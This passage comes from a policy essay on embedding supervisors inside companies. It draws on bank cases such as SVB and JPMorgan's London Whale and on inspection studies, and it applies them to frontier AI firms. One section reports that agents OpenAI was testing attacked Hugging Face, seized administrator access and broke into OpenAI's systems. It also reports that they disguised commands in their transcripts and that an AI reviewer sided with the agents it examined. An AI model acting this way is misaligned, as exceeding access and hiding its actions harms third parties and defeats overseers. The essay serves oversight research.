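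He puts more weight on careers inside the agency, where superiors control promotions, bonuses and assignments. When superiors reject a supervisor's concern, that supervisor loses influence with colleagues. The bank may also learn of it and feel free to ignore the supervisor's later demands, even if the two were never friendly. Even without an order, it is safer for staff to avoid subjects that their superiors dislike. They may also keep quiet about subjects on which their leaders have said nothing, in case they are refused.

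Leaders who want tough supervision can produce a similar silence by accident. The priorities they name accumulate into a checklist, which supervisors work through conscientiously. Finishing the list gives supervisors some protection if the bank later fails, and they risk a reprimand if they neglect an item to pursue a danger that isn't listed. Many supervisors have discussed this with Tarullo over the years, and they generally told him that a bank failure is unlikely and far off, while the consequences of departing from the leadership's priorities are immediate. Supervisors can then bother a bank about minor faults and still miss a major one, which is close to what happened at SVB.

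Outside pressure does little to correct this, because in good times few people want banks to lend less. In 2006 members of Congress from both parties attacked draft guidance on commercial property lending, and over the following years more than 500 banks failed, many with large losses on such loans. As in Leaver's model, the public hears about harsh decisions but not lenient ones. Agency leaders can therefore relax supervision without openly changing a rule, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation". One method is to demand more proof before staff can begin an enforcement action.

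His evidence is only suggestive. He calls his conversations with supervisors unscientific, and he acknowledges that the SVB reviews seldom show who raised a concern and who overruled it. Post-mortems also leave out the banks that good supervision saved. But if he is right, supervisors should hold back most on subjects their leaders dislike, however well they get on with the bank, which is not what capture would predict. The technology action that staff abandoned in 2021 fits his explanation, although it is only one case.

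Tarullo expects small procedural reforms to help only a little. He would have regulators try an AI system that flags possible risks at banks. The system would have no promotion at stake if someone dismissed its warning, and supervisors and their superiors would record what they decided about each risk.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

US bank regulators have since given supervisors fewer people and narrower grounds for objecting. Tarullo describes the main changes:

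- In October 2025 the Federal Reserve was planning to cut its supervision staff by 30%. The Comptroller's office was also losing staff.
- The same month, the Comptroller's office and the FDIC proposed to define an unsafe practice mainly as one likely to cause material harm to a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal but adopted a similar policy.
- In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" with deficient governance, provided that its capital and liquidity are satisfactory.
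- In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began to require specific approval for every horizontal review.

These changes concern how many supervisors there are and what they may pursue, not whether they sit inside the bank.

The case for them is that supervisors had been wasting their own time and the banks'. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants supervisors to focus less on "processes" and "documentation" and more on financial risk. SVB is a fair example, since the Federal Reserve OIG found that large-bank supervisors tended to concentrate on risk-management processes. Tarullo agrees that supervisors sometimes insist on their own idea of best practice when a bank's method works just as well. Even after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve also warned that more forceful oversight could add to banks' burdens or get in the way of lending.

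Tarullo nevertheless calls the exclusive focus on material financial risk "badly misguided", because a bank's figures can look healthy while its practices are making it fragile. SVB's history supports him. In November 2021 its finances looked strong and the six liquidity findings were about planning and testing, so a supervisor might have struggled to justify them under the new standard. Material harm would have been much easier to show by the third quarter of 2022, when the bank's unrealised losses equalled 110% of its capital, but SVB failed about six months later. In August 2022, SVB's parent company received satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity and a deficient one for governance. Under the 2025 system, it would apparently have counted as well managed.

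Regulators' leaders have also become less independent of the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from firing the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the FDIC and the Comptroller's office, whose leaders could then be fired over a policy disagreement and would have a strong reason to follow the administration's preferences on supervision. The court indicated that the Federal Reserve is an exception. But Tarullo thinks the president's appointees at all three banking agencies had accepted the administration's control before the ruling.

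## Can a supervisor judge a company that controls the information?

A supervisor who is brave and wants nothing from the company can still miss a serious danger if the company's reports leave it out. This was part of what happened in JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses of 2012. About 65 examiners and support staff worked inside the bank, the largest in the US, yet they learned from the press that one of its offices had built a position big enough to disturb world credit markets.

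An honest supervisor can misjudge a project by misunderstanding how the company chose its evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that a project is dangerous, and then receives a reassuring report. The supervisor believes the company would send such a report 90% of the time if the project were safe, but only 30% of the time if it were dangerous. The supervisor's estimate of the chance of danger then falls to 12.5%. That is below 25%, the lowest threshold at which escalating is worthwhile in the earlier model, so the supervisor stays silent. But if managers choose what goes into the report and would have sent a reassuring one 90% of the time either way, the report carries no information and the estimate should have stayed at 30%.

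### The examiners at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion in deposits that the bank did not need for lending. It also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The bank described this portfolio as a hedge, which should gain value when the bank's loans lose value. The portfolio's net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

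According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the lead capital markets examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had a team of ten, which spent most of its time on the bank's larger investment banking business. The Comptroller's office also had derivatives specialists in London, where the traders worked, but did not ask them to examine the portfolio. Officials had accepted the bank's description of the portfolio as low-risk hedging, and their priorities made sense if that description was right.

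From 2007 onwards, the investment office gave examiners lists of portfolios, but none of them included this portfolio's name. The examiners first saw the name in a routine risk report on 27 January 2012, when the portfolio had already lost nearly $100 million.

The examiners also stopped receiving some reports. The bank's monthly treasury report had included less and less about the investment office, and in January 2012 the section on it disappeared. The office had started its own monthly report without telling the examiners, who went without it for four months. They also did not receive the February and March reports in which a control group checked the office's valuations. They asked for the missing reports in April, after the press had exposed the trades. The bank sent them promptly, and the valuation reports arrived the same day.

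The examiners did notice when the investment bank's daily profit reports stopped early that year. They complained and had the reports back in less than a week, even though the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had personally ordered the halt because he thought the reports gave the regulator too much information. The examiners were willing to demand a report they were used to reading, so the investment office's reports seem to have disappeared unnoticed because nobody was expecting them.

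### How the risk halved overnight

In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much the bank might lose on a bad day. Staff in the investment office thought their existing model overstated the risk, and the bank hurriedly approved a new one while the office was still over its own limit. The new model cut the office's measured risk by about half without any sales. The bank kept the limit the same, so the traders could take on much more risk. It abandoned the model in May after finding calculation errors and a reliance on manual data entry.

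The examiners had received emails about the breach, the coming change of model, and the large drop in measured risk that the new model would produce. The Senate subcommittee found no sign that they asked about any of this. When the bank mentioned the change at a meeting in March, the examiners' notes contained no questions about it. They knew that the limit should normally have changed with the model, but they accepted the bank's plan to revise all its limits later.

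Their conversations with the bank went as follows:

| Date in 2012 | Subject | What the bank told examiners | What examiners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Plans for the quarter | The trading book would shrink | Accepted this |
| 9–10 April | Press reports about the trades | The portfolio was a "dedicated hedge" and no cause for concern | Asked which assets it protected, but got no answer |
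| 16 April | Losses | $580 million in the first quarter, when internal records showed $719 million, and $1.25 billion by mid-April | Took the presentation as honest |
| 19 April | A credit risk limit, exceeded by 1,074% and in breach for 71 days | A more "sensible" limit was coming | Accepted this and considered the matter closed by 23 April |
| 4 May | Losses | About $1.6 billion, when internal records showed $2.3 billion | Began daily meetings |
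| 9 May | Whether traders had misstated the portfolio's value | They had not | Doubted the answer and pursued it |

The official who spoke in January later said he had meant only that a regulatory measure of the portfolio's risk would fall. A few days before he spoke, traders had proposed reducing that measure by buying more derivatives, which would make the portfolio larger, but nobody told the examiners.

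### Concealment and failure to follow up

The examiners had no way to see some of what went wrong. From late January the traders valued their positions at unusually favourable prices, which hid $660 million of losses by the end of March. Profit reports for the investment office did not show the portfolio separately, so examiners could not have found even the losses that the traders admitted internally. The bank's risk chief defended the valuations in May, perhaps sincerely, but the bank did not acknowledge that they were wrong until July.

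The bank did disclose other warnings. Between January and April the investment office exceeded its risk limits and loss warning levels more than 330 times, and examiners received routine notices of these breaches. In 2011 the office had also repeatedly exceeded its stress limits, which it blamed on its synthetic credit trading. Examiners asked why, received no details and let the matter drop.

In March 2012 examiners received an internal audit report that mentioned a plan to expand the derivatives book. The bank had said in January that the book would shrink, so an examiner dismissed the report as out of date, trusting the bank's word over a document that contradicted it. In April a table from the bank showed that the supposed hedge would, on balance, lose money if borrowers' credit worsened, just as the bank's loans would. Examiners understood this at the time, and by then they had enough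 information to press harder. The Comptroller's office could not explain to the Senate subcommittee why they hadn't confronted the bank.

The Comptroller's office criticised its own examiners for failing to investigate the breaches, although the important emails were harder to spot at the time, among everything else that a bank with more than $2 trillion in assets sends its examiners. In 2010, the Comptroller's office had also told the investment office to document its investment decisions better. The investment office's reply covered only one of two groups of portfolios, leaving out the one that contained these trades, and examiners did not notice. They then put off checking what the investment office had done until autumn 2012.

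Supervisors' respect for the bank's expertise explains all of this better than friendship, which doesn't fit how the bank treated its examiners. The office's head, Ina Drew, spent 45 minutes objecting to the 2010 findings, and bank executives once called examiners "stupid". In early 2012 a junior examiner arrived to meet one risk manager and found the heads of risk from every business line waiting to argue with him, but his agency still issued its findings largely as he had drafted them. The official in charge of large-bank supervision did seem to respect the bank's expertise. The day after JPMorgan announced its losses, that official told the new Comptroller that the bank was good at managing financial risk and that the losses were mainly an embarrassment. The Comptroller asked whether the losses were "a little more than" an embarrassment.

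The New York Fed, which supervised JPMorgan's parent company, missed the danger too. It had spotted risks in the investment office and planned examinations in 2008, 2009 and 2010, but gave other work priority, according to American Banker's *N.Y. Fed Botched JPMorgan London Whale Scrutiny*. In a 2014 report, summarised in the Federal Reserve OIG's *Audits, Evaluations, and Inspections*, the inspector general found that the New York Fed and the Comptroller's office had missed a chance to discuss these risks and decide how to divide the work. It also found that New York Fed staff were unclear about what their continuous monitoring should produce, and that their JPMorgan teams seemed to depend too heavily on particular individuals. The Comptroller's office had a similar weakness. In late April a weekly summary showed losses of $1.4 billion, but the examiner who normally read it was on holiday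 and nobody else noticed the figure.

Concealment by a company and poor follow-up by its supervisor need different remedies. The Federal Reserve Board fined JPMorgan $200 million, citing the bank's failure to properly inform its directors and the Federal Reserve about weaknesses that managers had found. Such a fine gives companies a reason to be candid, but it doesn't make supervisors read the warnings they receive.

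### What an AI supervisor would need to see

An AI company's staff and systems produce nearly all the evidence that a supervisor would need:

| Evidence | Who produces it | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training decisions | Researchers and managers, in plans, messages and meetings | Rejected options, and anything settled in conversation |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Teams running the models, and automatic usage logs | Uses that staff class as experiments and do not log fully |
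| Test results | The company's evaluation team and any outside testers | Abandoned tests, earlier attempts and the exact test conditions |
| Incident logs | Monitoring systems, and the staff who decide what counts as an incident | Misbehaviour that staff record as an ordinary technical fault |
| Staff concerns | Individual employees | Anything people are afraid to write down |

A supervisor would rarely need the training code, which is among a company's most valuable secrets. Researchers' reasons for rewarding a certain behaviour, and any objections, would matter more. Automatic logs are harder for a manager to tidy up than a written summary, but the company still decides how long to keep the logs.

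Embedding supervisors would probably help most with training decisions and staff concerns. A supervisor who hears about a worry informally can ask for specific records. JPMorgan's examiners could not do that for one portfolio because they barely knew it existed.

The Decoder reported that METR, the third-party evaluator, has called for companies to log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and to open the most serious cases to deeper investigation. Consistent logs would make gaps easier to notice, as long as someone regularly checked for them.

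California's SB 53 already relies on companies' own evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. This is a sensible use of scarce public expertise, but an official who checks only a company's claims may never learn about a risk the company has made no claim about.

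### Checking the process or measuring the risk

A supervisor can examine how a company manages risk or try to measure the risk directly. Bank supervisors mostly examine the process and look closely at the underlying data when something seems wrong. At an AI company, a supervisor examining the process might ask who can stop a release, whether a bad test result has ever stopped one, and whether safety staff can object without going through the manager who wants to launch. To measure the risk directly, the supervisor would need to test the model or rerun one of the company's tests.

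Process reviews are cheaper and can cover dangers that nobody knows how to test for. They also leave the company responsible for its own safety. But a company can have every required procedure and still ignore the results. JPMorgan had risk limits, a process for approving models and a group that checked valuations, but staff responded to many breaches of the limits by raising the limit or changing the model.

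Direct measurement could have exposed the gap between JPMorgan's procedures and its actual position, but the company can also dispute measurements. In February 2012 one of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss. Staff in the investment office called the result "garbage". In May the bank's controller accepted first-quarter losses of $719 million, although pricing the same positions at the middle of the market range would have shown losses of about $1.2 billion.

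The examiners finally had good grounds to challenge JPMorgan's valuations because the firms on the other side of the trades valued the contracts differently. Those firms demanded more collateral from JPMorgan, in disputes that reached $690 million. JPMorgan began settling at their prices while still denying that its own had been wrong, which one examiner wrote "does not add up."

An AI supervisor will rarely have an independent measure against which to check a company's claims. Suppose a test suggests that a new model deceives its users when it expects to get away with it. The engineers reply that the model recognised an artificial situation and was playing along. They might be right. There is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to deceive people in real use, so the supervisor cannot show that the explanation falls outside an accepted range. This tends to give the company the advantage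 in the argument, because it nearly always knows the model best.

The supervisor could still ask the engineers to say, before anyone reruns the test, what result would prove them wrong. Someone outside the company could then run a more realistic version. This would make it harder for the engineers to find a new excuse for every bad result, though it would not settle how dangerous the model is. If the engineers could not name any result that would change their minds, the supervisor would have good reason to escalate.

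### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate the agents' behavior, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research who was working for METR under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what the investigators could and could not see.

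The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the third they received a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its findings after each return visit. If the investigators had left after two days, they would have published a less accurate account and might not have known it.

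OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover. The limits were considerable:

- The investigators could not examine earlier incidents during training or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.
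- They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It took out some context about how the main model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to 30, when METR's private version had more than 100.

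METR was free to describe the terms of its access, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. It could answer most of its questions about what the agents did. It could not determine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A supervisor would most need to answer these three questions before letting similar work continue.

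The investigators found a partial way to test whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An embedded supervisor could routinely run the same check. It works best when different people or systems produce the two sets of records, since a company that controls both could omit the same thing from each.

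The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR estimates that in at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised a command it was running. All the examples it found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out changes that left no trace. An honest, cooperative AI company could therefore give a supervisor false records without knowing it.

METR was also aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR says this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no duty to publish this much detail. Leicht complains that such evaluators get "all of six days" and then have to explain everything they were not allowed to do. Six days were still far more useful than no access, and OpenAI provided more data when METR asked for it.

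A permanent supervisor might have been able to act before the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, agents gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June. Their heavy use of the store caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, moved to a fresh copy of the store and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack began four days later. A supervisor could have asked what the agents had been doing and what would stop them from doing it again. But OpenAI could have pointed to a repaired flaw and a clean system, and even an honest supervisor who couldn't test that answer might have found nothing to escalate.

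### When the company's own AI reads the records

Even with complete access, a supervisor can have more material than people can read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time reading. METR therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise the records. It says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

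This made the investigators dependent on the company in a new way. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free computing and controlled how quickly they could use it, raising their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. The model's safety filters also interfered with the work until OpenAI supplied a version without the cybersecurity filters. A company that wanted to slow an investigation could refuse such requests, citing cost or security, and still claim to have handed over every record.

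The model also made mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose actions it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR asked a second agent to review the episode, and that agent suggested that the first reviewer had made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the agents had written well over a thousand pages of analysis.

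About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model METR was using to investigate them. METR found no specific case in which the model lied in its analysis, but said it might not have noticed. Tarullo hopes an AI system could flag risks at banks, partly because it would have no career to protect. A model trained by the supervised company may have no career to protect either, but it can share the faults of the systems under investigation.

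Using another developer's model would reduce that problem, but a company would have good reason not to send its secrets to a competitor. Supervisors could instead run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on secure machines at the company. Such models are some months behind the best private ones and might miss more misconduct. Whichever model they use, supervisors could measure how much it misses by including records of misconduct that they have already examined by hand in the material it reviews. They would have to choose those records themselves and keep their choices from the company.

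## What do statistical studies show about familiarity, presence and future jobs?

Inspectors who return to a site they know usually report somewhat fewer problems than newcomers do, but banks that get more supervision still tend to take fewer risks. Researchers found these patterns by comparing large numbers of inspections and banks. Case histories don't allow such comparisons, because nobody knows what a newcomer would have reported about Goldman Sachs or Silicon Valley Bank. None of the studies concerns AI companies, and many of the inspectors in them visited sites rather than being stationed there.

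### Do returning inspectors report less?

Researchers can measure the effect of familiarity by comparing what returning inspectors and newcomers report about the same site. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied a company whose auditors check factories for global brands, looking for violations such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage and blocked exits. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) studied unannounced government inspections of restaurants in Florida. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants. It examined whether a plant's products were more likely to need recalling after an inspection by an investigator who had visited the plant before.

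| Study | Sample | Effect of familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Short and colleagues | 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, 2004–2009 | 4% fewer violations (6.2 instead of 6.5) if someone on the team had audited the factory before |
| Jin and Lee | 426,831 inspections of 60,976 restaurants, 2004–2010 | A newcomer reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit |
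| Ball and colleagues | 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls, 2000–2006 | Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third |

These comparisons would be misleading if agencies sent familiar inspectors to cleaner sites, or if sites improved with each visit. Short and colleagues therefore compared audits of the same factory and allowed for its improvement over time. Auditors found nearly one fewer violation in a factory's second audit than in its first, regardless of who carried it out. The auditing company said it assigned auditors based on their languages, their availability and each team's need for a qualified leader.

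In Florida, the raw gap between newcomers and returning inspectors was 27%. It shrank to 13–18% after Jin and Lee accounted for differences in inspectors' strictness. They also checked whether the agency was sending newcomers to dirtier restaurants and found that this did not explain the gap. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows that the result of a medical device plant's last inspection did not predict whether the same investigator would return.

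The effect in factories is small, about a third of a violation per audit. A returning auditor might also leave out trivial violations to concentrate on serious ones, which would look like leniency in a simple count. The recall figures are more alarming, but only 171 of the 4,767 inspections were an investigator's third visit to a plant. Recalls can also reflect good work, since an investigator who knew a plant well and pushed it to withdraw bad products would raise the recall rate.

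In factories and restaurants, familiarity reduced reported violations by between 4% and about 15%, a drop that includes violations the inspectors missed as well as any they kept quiet about. This is much smaller than the drop in the earlier example, where a supervisor's willingness to escalate had to fall by more than half before embedding would harm the public. But a restaurant inspector who visits twice a year is far less familiar with the site than someone who talks to the same engineers every day.

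### Friendship, attention or adaptation?

Jin and Lee think two things other than friendliness best explain the fall in reported violations. First, a returning inspector goes straight to the places that had problems last time, while a new one checks everywhere. Second, restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things first, so the next inspector, with different priorities, finds plenty to report.

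They reject regulatory capture because a restaurant had little to gain from it. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861. A separate branch of the agency set the fine, and the restaurant could appeal. An owner who wanted to bribe the inspector would also have had good reason to do it on the first visit. This is a good argument against bribery, but it doesn't rule out an inspector who has come to like the owner.

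The timing of the drop in reported violations is better evidence against friendship as the cause. Reported violations fell sharply the first time an inspector returned, typically about six months after the first visit, and changed little on later visits. Friendship would presumably grow more slowly, so reports would become milder with each visit.

The results for medical devices are similar. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows that returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to call for official action, the most serious outcome of an inspection. The risk of a recall was higher only when the same investigator made consecutive visits, not when a colleague had inspected the plant in between. An investigator's friendship with a plant manager would probably survive one visit by a colleague, but the plant could not prepare as easily for someone it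 did not expect. In INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), Siemsen similarly suggested that familiarity might allow a plant to relax its standards.

Inspection results also predicted recalls well when the investigator was new to the plant, but became unreliable as the investigator gained experience there. If the same holds for supervisors inside AI companies, a clean report from a supervisor's third year would deserve less trust than one from the first, even if the supervisor was equally honest in both.

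Short and colleagues could not tell which mechanism operated in factories. Managers at auditing firms told them that sending the same people back could make an audit quicker, which is consistent with auditors searching less. In their data, a team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. By that measure, familiarity had about as large an effect as two training courses.

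An AI company could adapt to its supervisor without anyone intending to deceive. If a supervisor always asks about cybersecurity tests, staff will have those results ready and may spend less time on tests that nobody asks about. Telling the supervisor to be tougher would not solve this, because they could question staff hard about cybersecurity and still learn nothing about the other tests.

### When an examiner expects a successor

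Agencies often rotate examiners between banks to protect their judgment, but nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether this changes what examiners report. According to American Banker, the FDIC required rotation for its examiners in charge but not for its large-bank case managers. Comparing the two groups could have provided a test, but only a rough one, because their jobs differ.

The closest evidence comes from bank loan officers. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied internal reports from a commercial bank that routinely reassigned them. Officers tended to leave out bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. When they expected to hand a borrower to a colleague, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news about whether the borrower would repay.

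The reason seems to be that officers expected their successors to find the problem anyway. Reporting it themselves did less damage to their careers than having a successor expose it. In the earlier model of when a supervisor gains from escalating, the prospect of a successor raises *q*, the chance that someone traces a missed problem to the supervisor. Rotation can therefore improve reports before anybody has moved, even if the supervisor and the company remain on excellent terms.

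This is less certain to work at an AI company. A successor at a bank can soon see whether a borrower is paying. A new AI supervisor might need a year to understand why a training decision was dangerous, and by then might have made the same mistake. The loan officers were also hiding their own errors of judgment, but a supervisor may stay silent for other reasons, such as expecting superiors to say no.

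### Does more supervision make banks safer?

Supervisors spend more time on risky banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision appear to make banks riskier. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using the geography of Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve assigns each bank holding company to one of 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. A medium-sized company may be among the five largest in a district with few big banks, while a very similar company ranks tenth in another district.

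Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks, so a company's size rank within its district affects how much attention it gets. Using confidential records of how supervisors spent their time between 2006 and 2014, Hirtle and colleagues found that top-ranked companies received at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. They then matched top-ranked companies with similar but lower-ranked ones in other districts and compared the two groups' results from 1991 to 2014.

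The companies that got more attention were safer by several measures. The share of their loans that borrowers were failing to repay was roughly 15–25% lower, and their earnings varied only 60% as much. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The differences were greatest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage.

Hirtle and colleagues acknowledged that closer supervision might fail if a bank gained influence over its supervisors. If that happened at the banks they studied, it did not cancel the benefits of the extra attention. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for continuous supervision, because many of the interactions studied were ordinary meetings and reviews of internal reports rather than formal enforcement.

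The study by Hirtle and colleagues has several weaknesses. The leading bank in a region may be safer for reasons that the matching missed, such as a loyal local customer base. The researchers could count hours of supervision but not judge their quality. They also worked for the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer, although their method did not depend on anyone's opinion of supervisors. And a bank's supervision hours can double because twice as many people examine it, without any of them becoming closer to its staff.

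A more dramatic test came in the 1980s at the Federal Home Loan Bank for the ninth district, which supervised savings and loans, also called thrifts, in several southern states. The bank had to move its headquarters from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas "as rapidly as possible", and most of its supervision staff quit instead. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division left, and two field agents remained to cover almost 500 savings and loans.

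*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche 2017) compared these thrifts with others that faced identical rules but kept their supervisors. The thrifts that had lost their supervisors took on much more risk. They made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital (Kandrac and Schlusche 2021, the published version). More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

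In 1986 the national regulator brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for a six-week blitz. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the additional risk-taking then stopped. The visitors had no long relationship with the thrifts, so supervisors apparently did not need to know a company well to restrain it.

The main doubt about the study is that oil prices collapsed in 1986, so Texan lenders might have stopped expanding anyway. Kandrac and Schlusche reduced this problem by also comparing the thrifts with commercial banks in the same region, which had different supervisors. The study is also limited because it compares ordinary supervision with almost none. This makes it strong evidence for having enough supervisors but weaker evidence for putting them inside the company.

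Hirtle and colleagues cite two 2017 studies that come closer to testing physical presence. Both examined what happened when regulators closed supervisory offices, and they suggest that banks took more risk and became less profitable after nearby supervisors left. But closing an office may reduce the attention supervisors pay to a bank as well as increase their distance from it, and working in the same city as a bank is different from working inside it.

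### Local sympathy and local knowledge

State-chartered banks in the US allow an unusually clean comparison between state and federal supervisors. The two agencies take turns examining the same bank on a 12- or 18-month schedule, so neither can time its exams for when the bank looks especially strong or weak. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare how the two agencies applied identical rules. The sample covered banks with under $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Most of the analysis left out banks that already had very poor ratings.

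Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, according to *Inconsistent Regulators*. State supervisors raised ratings more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades at the next examination.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that banks were more likely to end up in severe distress where state supervisors were more lenient relative to their federal counterparts. This points to leniency rather than better knowledge of local banks. If state supervisors had been milder because they understood the banks better, the banks they treated gently should have turned out safer than the federal ratings implied.

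The causes seem to be that state regulators cared more about the local economy and had fewer staff and less money. The study found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job in banking, as an explanation. Concern for the local economy is different from friendship with a banker, but it could affect an AI supervisor in a similar way. An official who sees every day how much work would stop if a release were delayed may give that more weight than a distant colleague would.

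The study compares state and federal agencies, which differ in their budgets, staff and political oversight, and which both send examiners to the bank. Its results therefore cannot show what would happen if the same federal examiner moved closer to the bank.

Taking decisions away from the supervisors nearest a company can reduce favouritism, but it can also leave the decision-makers less informed. Haselmann, Singla and Vig compared local and central supervisors of banks and found that local ones gave larger banks preferential treatment. The central supervisor treated banks more equally but had less information about them. Under central supervision, some particularly risky lending also moved from large banks to small ones.

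### How much depends on the individual supervisor?

Differences between individual inspectors can be much larger than the effect of familiarity. In Florida, Jin and Lee estimated how many violations each inspector tended to report, allowing for the restaurant and the date. The average inspection found 7.9 violations, and apart from a few outliers, the inspectors' estimates ranged from 6 below the baseline to 16 above it. A lenient inspector on a first visit could easily report fewer violations than a strict one on a tenth visit.

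Bank examiners also vary in how they rate banks. Repullo (2025), in *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise*, notes that they use a great deal of discretion and move periodically between banks. These moves let researchers separate an examiner's habits from the condition of one bank. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, found that who examined a bank partly predicted its rating. On average, examiners gave about half the weight in a rating to their subjective view of the bank's management, which was a major source of disagreement.

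*Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the study, found that a tougher examiner caused a bank to raise capital and cut lending for years. Some banks also reduced lending in advance because they could not predict how strict their next examiner would be. Strictness is not always good, because a harsh rating from an unusually harsh examiner may lead a bank to cut back on sound loans.

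Examiners' discretion still added useful information. Their ratings predicted a bank's later deterioration more accurately than a simple model using only hard data. Machine-learning models did even better at narrow forecasting tasks, but they did not reproduce examiners' overall assessments. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues concluded that moderate limits on how examiners weigh subjective factors would make ratings more accurate and consistent.

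Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the ratings of US bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the bank's earlier ratings, its finances and market data. These explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings, so a distant analyst with the same data could have predicted most of it. Ratings differed more from the predictions when examiners had more access to private information, as one would expect if supervisors learn something new from that access.

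But some of the departures had nothing to do with access. Some examiners were consistently stricter or more lenient than others, and ratings moved with the economic cycle. Unexpectedly strict ratings led banks to lend less and hold more capital, while unexpectedly lenient ones were followed by more risk-taking. The lenient ratings may not have caused all of that risk-taking, because a bank about to expand might also have been good at impressing its examiner.

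Both studies are about bank ratings. Examiners have to give a rating, but they can decide not to mention a worry. The studies therefore show a good deal about how differently supervisors judge similar evidence, but much less about which supervisors keep their worries to themselves.

There are also far fewer frontier AI companies than banks. One unusually lenient examiner in a thousand has little effect on the banking system, but with about five frontier companies, the lead supervisor at each would matter a great deal. Chance differences between those five people could easily be larger than any average effect of closeness to the company.

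### Who chooses and pays the auditor

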